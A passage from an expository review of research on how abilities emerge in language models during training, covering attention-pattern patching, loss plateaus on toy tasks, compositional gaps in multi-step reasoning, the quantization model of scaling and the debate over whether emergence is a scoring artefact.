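To find out what changes when an ability appears, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that has the ability with the one just before it. They ran the later checkpoint on a prompt and recorded every head's attention pattern. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's pattern with the later version (a technique called patching), and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.

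After testing each head, they selected the 16 with the largest effects, excluding heads whose only change was to put more attention on the first token, which many heads do regardless of the text. Replacing all 16 attention patterns restored most of the missing performance, and replacing fewer restored less. In the repetition task, two of the selected heads had changed from spreading attention almost evenly to showing clear previous-token and copying patterns.

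Everything else in the earlier checkpoint stayed the same, including its feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and the information its heads pass on. The earlier checkpoint could therefore produce the answer once its heads attended to the right tokens. This is good causal evidence that attention patterns were an important part of what it lacked.

The experiment has limits, however. In the repetition task, a pattern that points to the 9 reveals much of the answer. The researchers also chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure recovery. They did not replace the feedforward layers for comparison.

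In the 410-million-parameter models, different repetition prompts depend on some of the same heads, but much of the mechanism differs from one prompt to another. Between the sets of 16 heads for two prompts, the shared heads made up on average 23 per cent of the distinct heads in the two sets combined, compared with about 5 per cent for random sets.

Many of the attention heads responsible for an ability can also change later in training while the ability remains. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied three models with about a billion active parameters and found that the heads performing induction early in training overlapped with the final ones by only about a third.

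### A toy task with a known pattern

In natural text, nobody knows exactly which attention patterns a model should learn. Baherwani and colleagues therefore built a toy task called a sparse linear map. The input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits is 1 if the sum of three particular input bits is odd and 0 if it is even. The experimenters choose the three inputs for each output bit at the start and keep them fixed, and the network has to discover them from examples.

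A one-layer transformer's loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped in steps, each when the network learned one row. In one closely examined drop, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the right inputs for one output bit. Networks trained from different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

The researchers then added a bonus to the attention scores for the correct inputs. The plateaus disappeared, and the network learned the task almost immediately. In a harder version with eight inputs per output bit, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

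In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025), who introduced the method of biasing attention, tested which finished parts of a network speed up learning on a task with running sums. Supplying the finished attention weights removed the plateau, but supplying the finished feedforward layers or embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) did not. They also found that attention improved gradually during the plateau, while the loss hardly moved.

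Longer sequences make the right pattern harder to find. In a second toy task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Baherwani and colleagues found that wider rows lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every width.

Models probably learn from text less abruptly than the linear map suggests. Knowing two of the three inputs gives no information about whether the sum is odd, so a partly correct attention pattern doesn't improve the network's predictions. In natural text, attending to some of the relevant words usually improves the prediction a little.

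### One pattern or several parts

In Okawa and colleagues' multiplicative account, a composite ability appears when the last of its separately learned components is in place. The patching and toy experiments suggest that the bottleneck is instead learning a sparse attention pattern. But learning even one such pattern can involve several parts that depend on each other.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified attention layer that must find one relevant token and learn how to use it. The layer's useful output depends on the product of the attention on that token and the strength of the weights that process it. With T tokens, that attention starts at 1/T, so the weights learn slowly at first, and attention can't improve until they have learned something. After that, each speeds up the other. The length of the initial plateau grows roughly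 in proportion to T, or slightly faster.

In Okawa and colleagues' formula, by contrast, components improve independently, and the ability rises late but at an ordinary pace. Feedback between attention and the weights makes the rise accelerate, which fits the sudden jumps in Pythia better. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to compare the shapes of the two curves directly.

Induction heads also depend on several parts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a synthetic task while fixing selected parts to work throughout training as they would at the end of it. Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern did not remove the jump. They identified three parts that must work together: passing on the previous token, matching it with the current one, and copying the answer. When they supplied any two,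 the network learned the third fairly smoothly. The jump came from learning all three together. This is close to the multiplicative account, although these parts are steps inside a network rather than skills that a prompt could test.

Patching can't distinguish between these explanations. An induction head's attention pattern in the later checkpoint depends on a previous-token head and on successful matching, so copying the pattern into the earlier checkpoint skips both steps. The earlier checkpoint may therefore lack the pattern because several parts are unfinished, rather than because of a single obstacle.

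Baherwani and colleagues also didn't measure the components of their four Pythia tasks separately, so their results don't show whether skills such as translating a word and putting it in capitals combine as soon as a model has both. They studied only models with fewer than a billion parameters and leave open whether more sophisticated abilities depend on attention in the same way.

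## Whether language models solve composite tasks by applying the parts

The toy theories assume that a model solves a composite task by applying the task's components. Under the product rule, a model that gets each of two steps right 90 per cent of the time should get the whole task right 81 per cent of the time. It could do better if it also knows some final answers directly, because it could then succeed without one of the steps. It could do much worse if it knows both steps but can't use the result of one in the other.

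Most of the experiments below require the model to answer immediately. If it writes out the intermediate answer first, only a one-step question remains, and the model's score no longer shows whether it can combine the steps internally.

### Looking for the intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied 18 two-step tasks of the form g(f(x)). In one, f gives the antonym of an English word and g translates that antonym into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In others, the model must give the birth year of a film's director, or add 100 to a number and double the result. Each prompt contained ten examples that showed only inputs and final answers.

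The researchers used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer, f(x), inside the model. A language model normally turns the activity of its last layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. They scored f(x) by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it comes first in the ranking, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth.

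In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the English antonym rose to a high rank in the middle layers, before the Spanish word did. For films, the director's birth year appeared with no detectable trace of the director. Most examples clearly either showed the intermediate answer or didn't. In 82 per cent of those the model got right, the highest score for the intermediate answer was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

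A visible intermediate answer might still play no part in the result, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also intervened. They took the activity that carried one word's antonym from a run where the model was translating into a language other than Spanish. They then copied it into a run where the model was translating a different word's antonym into Spanish. The original answer lost most of its support, and the Spanish word for the copied antonym gained some. The model was therefore applying the second step to the intermediate answer. The effects were smaller for other tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) adds some support with several of the same tasks. It identifies attention heads for each component, such as "country" and "capital city", and finds that they also affect the answer when a model names the capital of the country where a park is.

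The best predictor of which route a model took was how it represents inputs and outputs. A model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every input token, and a similar list for every token it can produce. For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the embedding of any x gives roughly the list for g(f(x)). The better this approximation fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer, f(x), with a squared correlation of 0.65. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the model treats such a task as a single basic skill, though a person would describe it as two steps.

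That correlation was computed from only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the other six, and three of the 12 differ only in the language of the translation. It also fell to 0.30 with a different method of reading the model's activity. Failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one, because the model could store the director's name in a form that neither method can read.

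### The gap between the parts and the whole

The route a model took had little to do with its accuracy. Models often failed on a whole task after getting both steps right separately. Researchers call the share of such cases the compositionality gap. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 20 to 100 per cent depending on the task. On a set of four tasks, the gap fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 per cent in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, but it did not shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could reason at length before answering, had a gap of 18 per cent.

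Some of this gap arises because the model had to work out the task from the examples in the prompt. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to closing it.

Small models do worse on composite tasks than on their parts, even when the question is explicit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 chains of well-known facts. The models got 19 or 20 right on each step, but only 11 to 14 right on the full chain. A typical error was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model was 96 per cent accurate at moving forward from one day of the week to another. The product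 rule predicts 92 per cent accuracy for two such moves in a row, but the model scored 36 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

A little arithmetic shows how much direct knowledge could make up for this. Let B be the chance that a model gets both steps right when tested on them separately. Let c be its success rate on the whole task in those cases, and d its success rate in all other cases. Then

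P(whole) = cB + d(1 − B)

A model that only applies the steps has c = 1 and d = 0, so its score is B, or 81 per cent in the example at the start. With a gap of 39 per cent, c is 0.61. Even if the model gave the right final answer from direct knowledge every time it failed a step, it would score only 0.61 × 0.81 + 0.19, or 68 per cent. Direct knowledge can lift the score above 81 per cent only if the gap is smaller than about 23 per cent.

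Both deviations can occur in one model. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 questions that required information from two documents in the prompt, and also asked it about each step separately. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, the model failed the first step in 33 per cent of the cases where its final answer was right. When the question and both documents were in English, the figure was 7 per cent.

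The model was still using the first document in these cases, although they look like direct answers. Removing that document's words lowered the probability of the right answer, and adding documents on similar topics made the model much less accurate. The model had probably extracted information that it failed to give when asked separately. A whole-task score above the product of the component scores can therefore also mean that the test of a component was too hard.

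Failures to combine the steps were less common here than in the tests of recalled facts. At most 18 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers came after it had got both steps right, so most of its errors involved a failed step, as expected under the product rule.

### Separate parts of the input

An older study shows that performance depends greatly on the type of composite task. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, gave models examples of two simple operations and then an input that required both. For instance, an asterisk meant that a word should be written in capitals and parentheses meant that two words should be swapped, so the right answer for "( * bell * ford )" was "FORD BELL". The table shows percentage accuracy for the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. For the last column, the prompt contained examples of the composite task itself.

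| Operations | First alone | Second alone | Product | Both | Both, with composite examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word, add one to a number | 99 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| Put a verb into the past tense, add one to a number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Capitalize two words and swap them | 100 | 100 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Add two numbers written as words and capitalize the result | 99 | 99 | 98 | 44 | 100 |
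| Swap two words and replace them with their opposites | 100 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 37 |

In the top two rows, each operation applies to its own piece of the input, and accuracy is close to the product or moderately below it. In the other rows, both operations apply to the same words, and accuracy is far below the product. Larger models generally did better on the tasks with separate pieces, but they did not consistently do better on the rest.

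Ramesh and colleagues' small transformers could combine operations on separate features of a string. Capitalizing and swapping also affect separate features, yet Llama 2 mostly failed to combine them. The difference may be that Ramesh and colleagues trained their networks on examples of combined operations. Putting such examples in the prompt had a similar effect on Llama 2, raising two of its three lowest composite scores to 100 per cent. On those two tasks, the model could carry out both operations together, but without the examples it usually failed to infer that the task required both.

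### How much data composition takes

If a network solves a composite task by applying sub-tasks it has already learned, it should need few examples of the composite task. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, tested this by training a 150-million-parameter network on four composite tasks together with all their sub-tasks. In one composite task, the network had to follow a trail of words through a list, where each word's last two letters match the next word's first two, and write down the neighbour of every word on the trail.

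The network needed about a million examples to learn that task, roughly ten times as many as it needed to learn all the sub-tasks from scratch. Training on the sub-tasks at the same time did not help significantly. The other three composite tasks also took more examples than their sub-tasks combined. Okawa and colleagues' formula instead implies that a network needs no extra training to gain a composite ability once it has the component abilities.

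The network used the same design as Meta's LLaMA models, but the researchers trained it from scratch on these puzzles alone, so it had none of the varied practice at combining skills that ordinary text may provide. They also tested GPT-4, which solved none of the word trails when it answered in text and 19 per cent when it could write and run code. OpenAI's newer o1-preview got 70 per cent right when they gave it a description of the method and let it write out its steps.

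### Why known facts fail to chain

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a model may need training examples that use a fact as part of a chain before it can use the fact that way. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 774 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled about 97 per cent of single facts but correctly answered only about 1 per cent of questions that combined facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

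The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-step questions about those people rose to as much as 76 per cent, but stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone else. The added text may have stated many of the answers, so the 76 per cent could reflect direct recall. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed near 1 per cent for both groups.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason why models fail to combine facts they know. They trained an eight-layer transformer on many invented facts and on two-step questions built from only some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been the second step of a training question. Otherwise it always failed, even though it knew both facts.

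The network's lower layers found the intermediate answer correctly in either case. For a single fact, these layers looked up the answer and the upper layers only had to output it. For a two-step question, the upper layers had to look up the second fact, which they had learned to do only for facts that training had used as the second step. Ramesh and colleagues proposed much the same explanation for their networks, which needed copies of a function in several layers. When Zhang and colleagues used a looped transformer, which ran the information through the same layers twice, the network could answer all types of two-step question.

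The behavior of larger pretrained models fits this explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two new facts, but they could sometimes combine a new fact with one from pretraining. Pretraining may have given them practice at using the older facts in chains.

Language models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that gave the birth years of three people, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked when one of the people in the second group was born. After training on a trillion tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.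 If models learn to chain facts in this way only in very large training runs, a composite ability could appear long after its components.

### Recombination without composition

A network can be good at new combinations and still fail at chains. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) studied small networks trained on many invented languages. In each test, a network saw 14 examples from a new language and had to interpret new expressions in it. The transformer got 95 per cent right. Other researchers had taken results like this as evidence of systematic composition.

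The researchers then showed the transformer examples of two functions, f, which reverses the order of its arguments, and g, which preserves it. The transformer solved most expressions that used each function once if it had seen examples in the same form. It also solved expressions that used f three times. But when an expression used f, then g, then f again, it got none right, although it could do the inner part and the outer step separately in 98.8 per cent of cases. Most of its answers were the ones that applying f three times would have given. When an expression used g, then f, then g, it got 2.6 per cent right, although it got both parts right separately every time.

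Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks fit new symbols into familiar structures rather than applying rules. These networks never saw ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that language models have the same weakness.

### Newer models

Recent models are much better than earlier ones at chaining facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, each question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models more tokens to compute with. Without these numbers, Claude Opus 4 got 17 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro got 46 per cent.

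Even these scores are far below the product of the accuracies on the separate steps. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7 per cent of the single facts, yet it did worse than Opus 4 on the two-step questions. As in Xu and colleagues' older tests, the models had much more trouble when one step depended on another's result. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 per cent right when adding two independently recalled numbers, but only 7.3 per cent when it then had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89 to 36 per cent.

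Some evidence suggests that current models work through intermediate steps. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that when Claude receives a multi-step math problem, the intermediate results appear in its internal activity in the right order, even though Claude doesn't write them out.

In an informal test of 24 prompts in September 2026, Rohan Subramani estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle chains of four or five steps without written reasoning, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani thinks a looped design may be the reason, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' results. But Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours, and Astra's training also differs from Sol's in other ways.

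Astra's accuracy also falls as a chain gets longer. One question led from a city to its airport to a chemical element, and Astra always answered correctly when the prompt named the city. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent when the prompt instead described the city as the last national capital along the longest river through Ulm, and to 20 per cent when "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaced "Ulm". Astra would almost certainly name Einstein's birth city correctly if asked directly, so the product rule predicts hardly any drop from that extra step.

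## Overlapping skills in natural text and smooth average curves

Toy experiments usually keep concepts separate. Okawa and colleagues' image generator could not draw a small blue triangle until it could colour shapes blue, so its score stayed near zero and then jumped. Natural text, by contrast, repeats each skill in thousands of contexts and mixes it with other skills, and a model can often make a decent prediction without the skill. A large language model may therefore improve gradually at everything, and the jumps in toy models may exist only because the experimenters removed the overlap that would have smoothed them out.

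The curves of large models seem to support this objection. Pretraining loss falls smoothly. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), performance on most of the 204 tasks in BIG-Bench also improved smoothly as models grew. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn in many small jumps, but they concede that a theory of smooth learning might be simpler.

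### Three reasons for a smooth curve

A model could learn to write "are" instead of "is" after "the keys" in several ways. It could remember the phrase "the keys are", use the plural ending, or copy the verb from an earlier sentence about keys. If it picks up these methods one by one, its predictions get a little better each time, so the learning itself is gradual, without a sudden jump.

Averaging can also produce a smooth curve, as it does with concepts that have different frequency thresholds. If the model learns the right verb for each noun suddenly, but at different times for different nouns, its average accuracy over a thousand nouns rises steadily.

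Scoring also affects whether the curve looks smooth. Suppose the probability of "are" rises steadily from 10 to 90 per cent. A score based on that probability also rises steadily, but a score based only on whether "are" is the model's first choice jumps when "are" overtakes "is".

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues' theory relies on averaging. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and the model learns the most used ones first.

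The theory also assumes that use follows a power law. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of predictions that need the kth most used quantum, then

p<sub>k</sub> ∝ k<sup>−(α+1)</sup>

Suppose that a prediction has a loss of b before the model learns the quantum it needs, and a lower loss of a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

L<sub>n</sub> = a + (b − a) × (p<sub>n+1</sub> + p<sub>n+2</sub> + …)

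For large n, the sum in brackets is close to a constant times the integral of k<sup>−(α+1)</sup> from n to infinity, which equals n<sup>−α</sup>/α. The excess loss, L<sub>n</sub> − a, is therefore proportional to n<sup>−α</sup>, a smooth power law, even though the model learns each quantum in a single step.

A model's size and data affect its loss by limiting the number of quanta, n, it can learn. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N<sup>−α</sup>. If a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last quantum it can learn from D examples satisfies Dp<sub>n</sub> = τ. Then n grows as D<sup>1/(α+1)</sup>, and the excess loss falls as D<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>. With α = 1, for example, ten times as many parameters cut the excess loss to a tenth, while ten times as much data cuts it to about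 a third. τ is the same kind of threshold that Okawa and colleagues found when they varied the number of pictures of a concept.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 toy tasks, in each of which a network saw 100 random bits and had to say whether the sum of three particular bits was odd. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. On each task, the loss stayed level and then dropped, and the network generally learned common tasks before rare ones. The average loss over all tasks followed a smooth power law. The experiment shows that the theory can work, but the researchers built the data to fit its assumptions.

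### The loss on single tokens

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smaller models, the mean loss fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, or by about 17 per cent for each tenfold increase in parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

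In the theory, a token whose loss improves at several model sizes must depend on several quanta. That explanation is hard to test, because enough small jumps can add up to almost any smooth curve. The sharp drops in loss are also uncertain evidence, since Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they could be noise. Training several models of each size with different seeds could have checked this.

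The losses in Pythia also do not fall into two groups, unlike those in the toy tasks, where the network had either learned a task or not. Losses near zero are by far the most common, but they add little to the mean. Most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, so it mainly reflects the tokens that a model still predicts badly and is a poor measure of the skills the model has mastered.

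Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which training would change the model's weights in similar ways. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that the sizes of these groups follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty that the researchers put at 0.2 or more. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows exponents from −1.04 to −1.44, which correspond to a loss that falls by between 9 and 64 per cent for each tenfold increase in parameters, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

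The theory also ignores how skills depend on one another. Nayak and Varshney object that it gives each piece of text only one skill, and Liu and colleagues similarly object that it treats skills as independent. The order in which a network learns skills also affects the predicted exponents. Liu and colleagues report in *Physics of Skill Learning* that the theory usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls over training steps. Their model, in which a network learns tasks one after another, seems to fit published results better, though they don't claim that it fully describes scaling.

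Researchers still find the theory useful. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why an architecture that can represent more kinds of computation also scales better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why larger models gain less when text is scarce, since repeating text doesn't add new rare skills.

But other theories also predict a power law in the loss, so finding one is not evidence that models learn in jumps. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses measured properties of text to calculate the exponent for how loss falls with more data, assuming that more data lets a model use longer contexts. Its theory does not assume a list of separate skills, and its predictions match the measured curves.

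### How overlap can line jumps up

Overlap between skills can also make an average curve more abrupt. Suppose a benchmark has 300 tasks, and a model goes from complete failure to complete success on each at some moment in training. The table compares three cases. In the first, each task requires its own part, and the model acquires these parts at moments spread evenly over three orders of magnitude of compute. In the second, all the tasks require one shared part, which the model acquires at 100 times the starting compute. In the third, each task requires both its own part and the shared one.

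| Compute, relative to the start | Own part only | Shared part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Just under 100 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the tasks need separate parts, the average rises by a third for every tenfold increase in compute and the 300 jumps aren't visible in it, but when they need a shared part, the average jumps all at once. When they need both, two thirds of the tasks succeed at the same moment and the rest follow gradually. The effect of overlap therefore depends on whether tasks share a part they can't do without or have several alternatives to it.

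In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) produced both effects in toy models. They first trained a network on 64 unrelated tasks of unequal frequency. Each task was to determine whether the sum of two particular bits was odd. The loss on each task dropped sharply, and common tasks tended to drop first. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task.

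They then trained a network on 32 composite tasks. Each combined a private part with a part that all the tasks shared, and the answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and 1 otherwise. In the task they examined closely, the loss fell to about half a bit when the network learned the private part. It stayed there until the network learned the shared part, then fell to nearly zero.

Suppose the network has learned only the private part. If that part is 0, the answer must be 1, whatever the shared part is, so the loss is zero. If it is 1, both answers are equally likely, so the loss is one bit. The two cases are equally common, which makes the average loss half a bit. Before the network has learned either part, its best prediction gives the answer 1 a probability of three quarters, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. Learning one part therefore reduces the loss in this task, unlike in Baherwani and colleagues'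 toy task with odd and even sums. Some of the difference between abrupt learning on toy tasks and learning on ordinary text may come from the rules that experimenters choose for combining the parts.

Minniti and colleagues also trained a network that could either learn a simple function first and build composite functions on it, or learn the composites directly. The network learned the simple function first when each composite appeared about as often as the simple function, but it learned most of the composites first when they appeared five times as often. The functions were the same in both cases, so the prediction that a model learns components before composites holds only for some mixtures of data. Natural text contains many common phrases that a model can learn whole, which may favour learning composites directly.

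### The dispute over scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many reported jumps come from strict scoring. Let q be the probability that a model gets one token of an answer right, and suppose q rises smoothly with model size. If the answer has five tokens and errors are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability q<sup>5</sup>. The expected number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − q).

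| Chance of getting one token right | Answers exactly right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

This is the product rule applied to tokens. Okawa and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why a real composite ability appears late, so the arithmetic can't show whether a jump is an illusion. The answer depends partly on whether a nearly right answer deserves partial credit. Quanta Magazine points out that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34 is. But it also reports that Jason Wei, who compiled a list of emergent abilities, thinks only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

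Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument by having four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The share of exactly right answers seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. A small test can make a low success rate look like zero, and when the researchers used more questions, even the small models got more answers exactly right than they would by chance.

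Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench. More than 92 per cent of the claims were based on one of two scores, which check whether the answer matches exactly or whether the model's first choice on a multiple-choice question is right. This figure would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used one of those scores anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues add that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, score and model family that some should show a jump by chance.

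In another test, they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, and the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

Du and colleagues explain why gradual improvement in the Brier score can mislead. On a question with four options, a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2, while a model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. In their own models, the Brier score on two exam benchmarks improved early in training but got no better than 0.75 until the pretraining loss reached about 2.2, the same threshold they had found with their other metrics.

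A shared obstacle, such as the answer format that some of Zhao, Qin and colleagues' models failed to learn, would make scores in law, history and mathematics rise together. But the multiple-choice format is unlikely to explain all of this bend, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved steadily from the start in the models that showed the bend. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams are harder.

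A strict score can also be continuous. For their toy addition task, Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced exact matching with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which still requires every token to be right but has no cut-off. Even on this measure, their training runs split into a group that succeeded and one that failed.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that real emergence remains possible and that only some earlier claims look like artefacts. Alex Tamkin, an Anthropic researcher, told Quanta Magazine that jumps remain in some tests with one-step answers or continuous scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reaches the same conclusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump remains after switching to a continuous score, changing the prompts, and splitting the questions by difficulty, because mixing easy and hard questions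 can itself create an apparent threshold.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps hidden by a smooth loss curve without deciding in advance which skills to test. Their method tracks each token's loss separately and divides every change in it according to the direction in which the weights moved.

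Training moves a model's weights through a space with millions of dimensions. The researchers chose directions in this space in which the loss has the sharpest curvature. For each token, they estimated how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along each direction. They then grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction, assuming that these tokens need the same skill.

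The researchers first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position but did not identify carrying, in which a 1 passes to the next column. In the best group, 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry. When the researchers also split the loss by direction, that share rose to 97 per cent.

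They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens that they could describe in simple grammatical terms. In one group, the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The loss on this group changed suddenly along one direction, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

The method is good at finding related tokens, but it is weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly. If the total loss on a group of tokens falls smoothly, the model's predictions for those tokens are improving smoothly, whatever happens along one direction. The method also places a breakthrough at the moment when a curve accelerates most, but even a curve that changes gradually has such a moment. It counts the breakthrough as hidden if that moment comes after the ordinary loss has levelled off, as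 it did for 36 per cent of the groups in the addition task.

The researchers tested only small models. The method needs a lot of computation and very frequent checkpoints. In the addition task, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, far more often than Pythia's developers did.

### Toy data closer to natural text

Toy data can include some of the features it is criticized for lacking. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied data with both a hierarchy and uneven frequencies in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. Each example starts from a label. A rule replaces the label with a group of symbols, further rules replace each of those symbols, and so on for L levels. There are v symbols at each level and m rules for each symbol. The network is given only the final string and must predict the label.

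If all rules are equally common, the network's accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as training data grows. It learns the rules together, at about vm<sup>L</sup> examples. With 25 symbols (v), 25 rules per symbol (m) and two levels (L), that is about 15,600 examples.

Cagnetta and colleagues then made the rules at one level follow Zipf's law, so that the kth most common rule had a frequency proportional to k<sup>−(1+a)</sup>. Rarer rules now needed more data, so each rule had its own threshold. The S-shaped curve became a power law, with an error that eventually fell as P<sup>−a/(1+a)</sup> for P training examples, the same exponent that Michaud and colleagues derived for data. The uneven frequencies smoothed the average curve but did not change how the network learned a single rule.

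When the network is instead trained to predict the next token, it learns the hierarchy in steps, as more data lets it use longer stretches of the string. The loss follows a power law even when all rules are equally common. Making some rules more common changes the details of the curve but not its overall slope. Language models also learn by predicting the next token, so their smooth loss curves may come from the hierarchical structure of language as well as from the unequal frequencies of its parts.

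Repetition and overlap also affect whether a model learns to combine skills at all. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, built tasks from a set of modules. Each module was a table of weights, and adding several modules produced a small network. A larger network received a description of which modules had been added and had to imitate the small network. In some experiments, the researchers held back up to 99.9 per cent of the possible combinations from training.

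Ordinary networks got better at the held-back combinations as Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of training tasks and the size of the network. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The researchers also proved that a network can approximate every combination with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorizing the combinations would take exponentially more neurons.

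This worked only if every module appeared in training and no group of modules appeared only with one another. The second condition is similar to the connectedness of graphs in the percolation theories. Making a few modules very rare clearly reduced success on new combinations, but making a few especially common did not.

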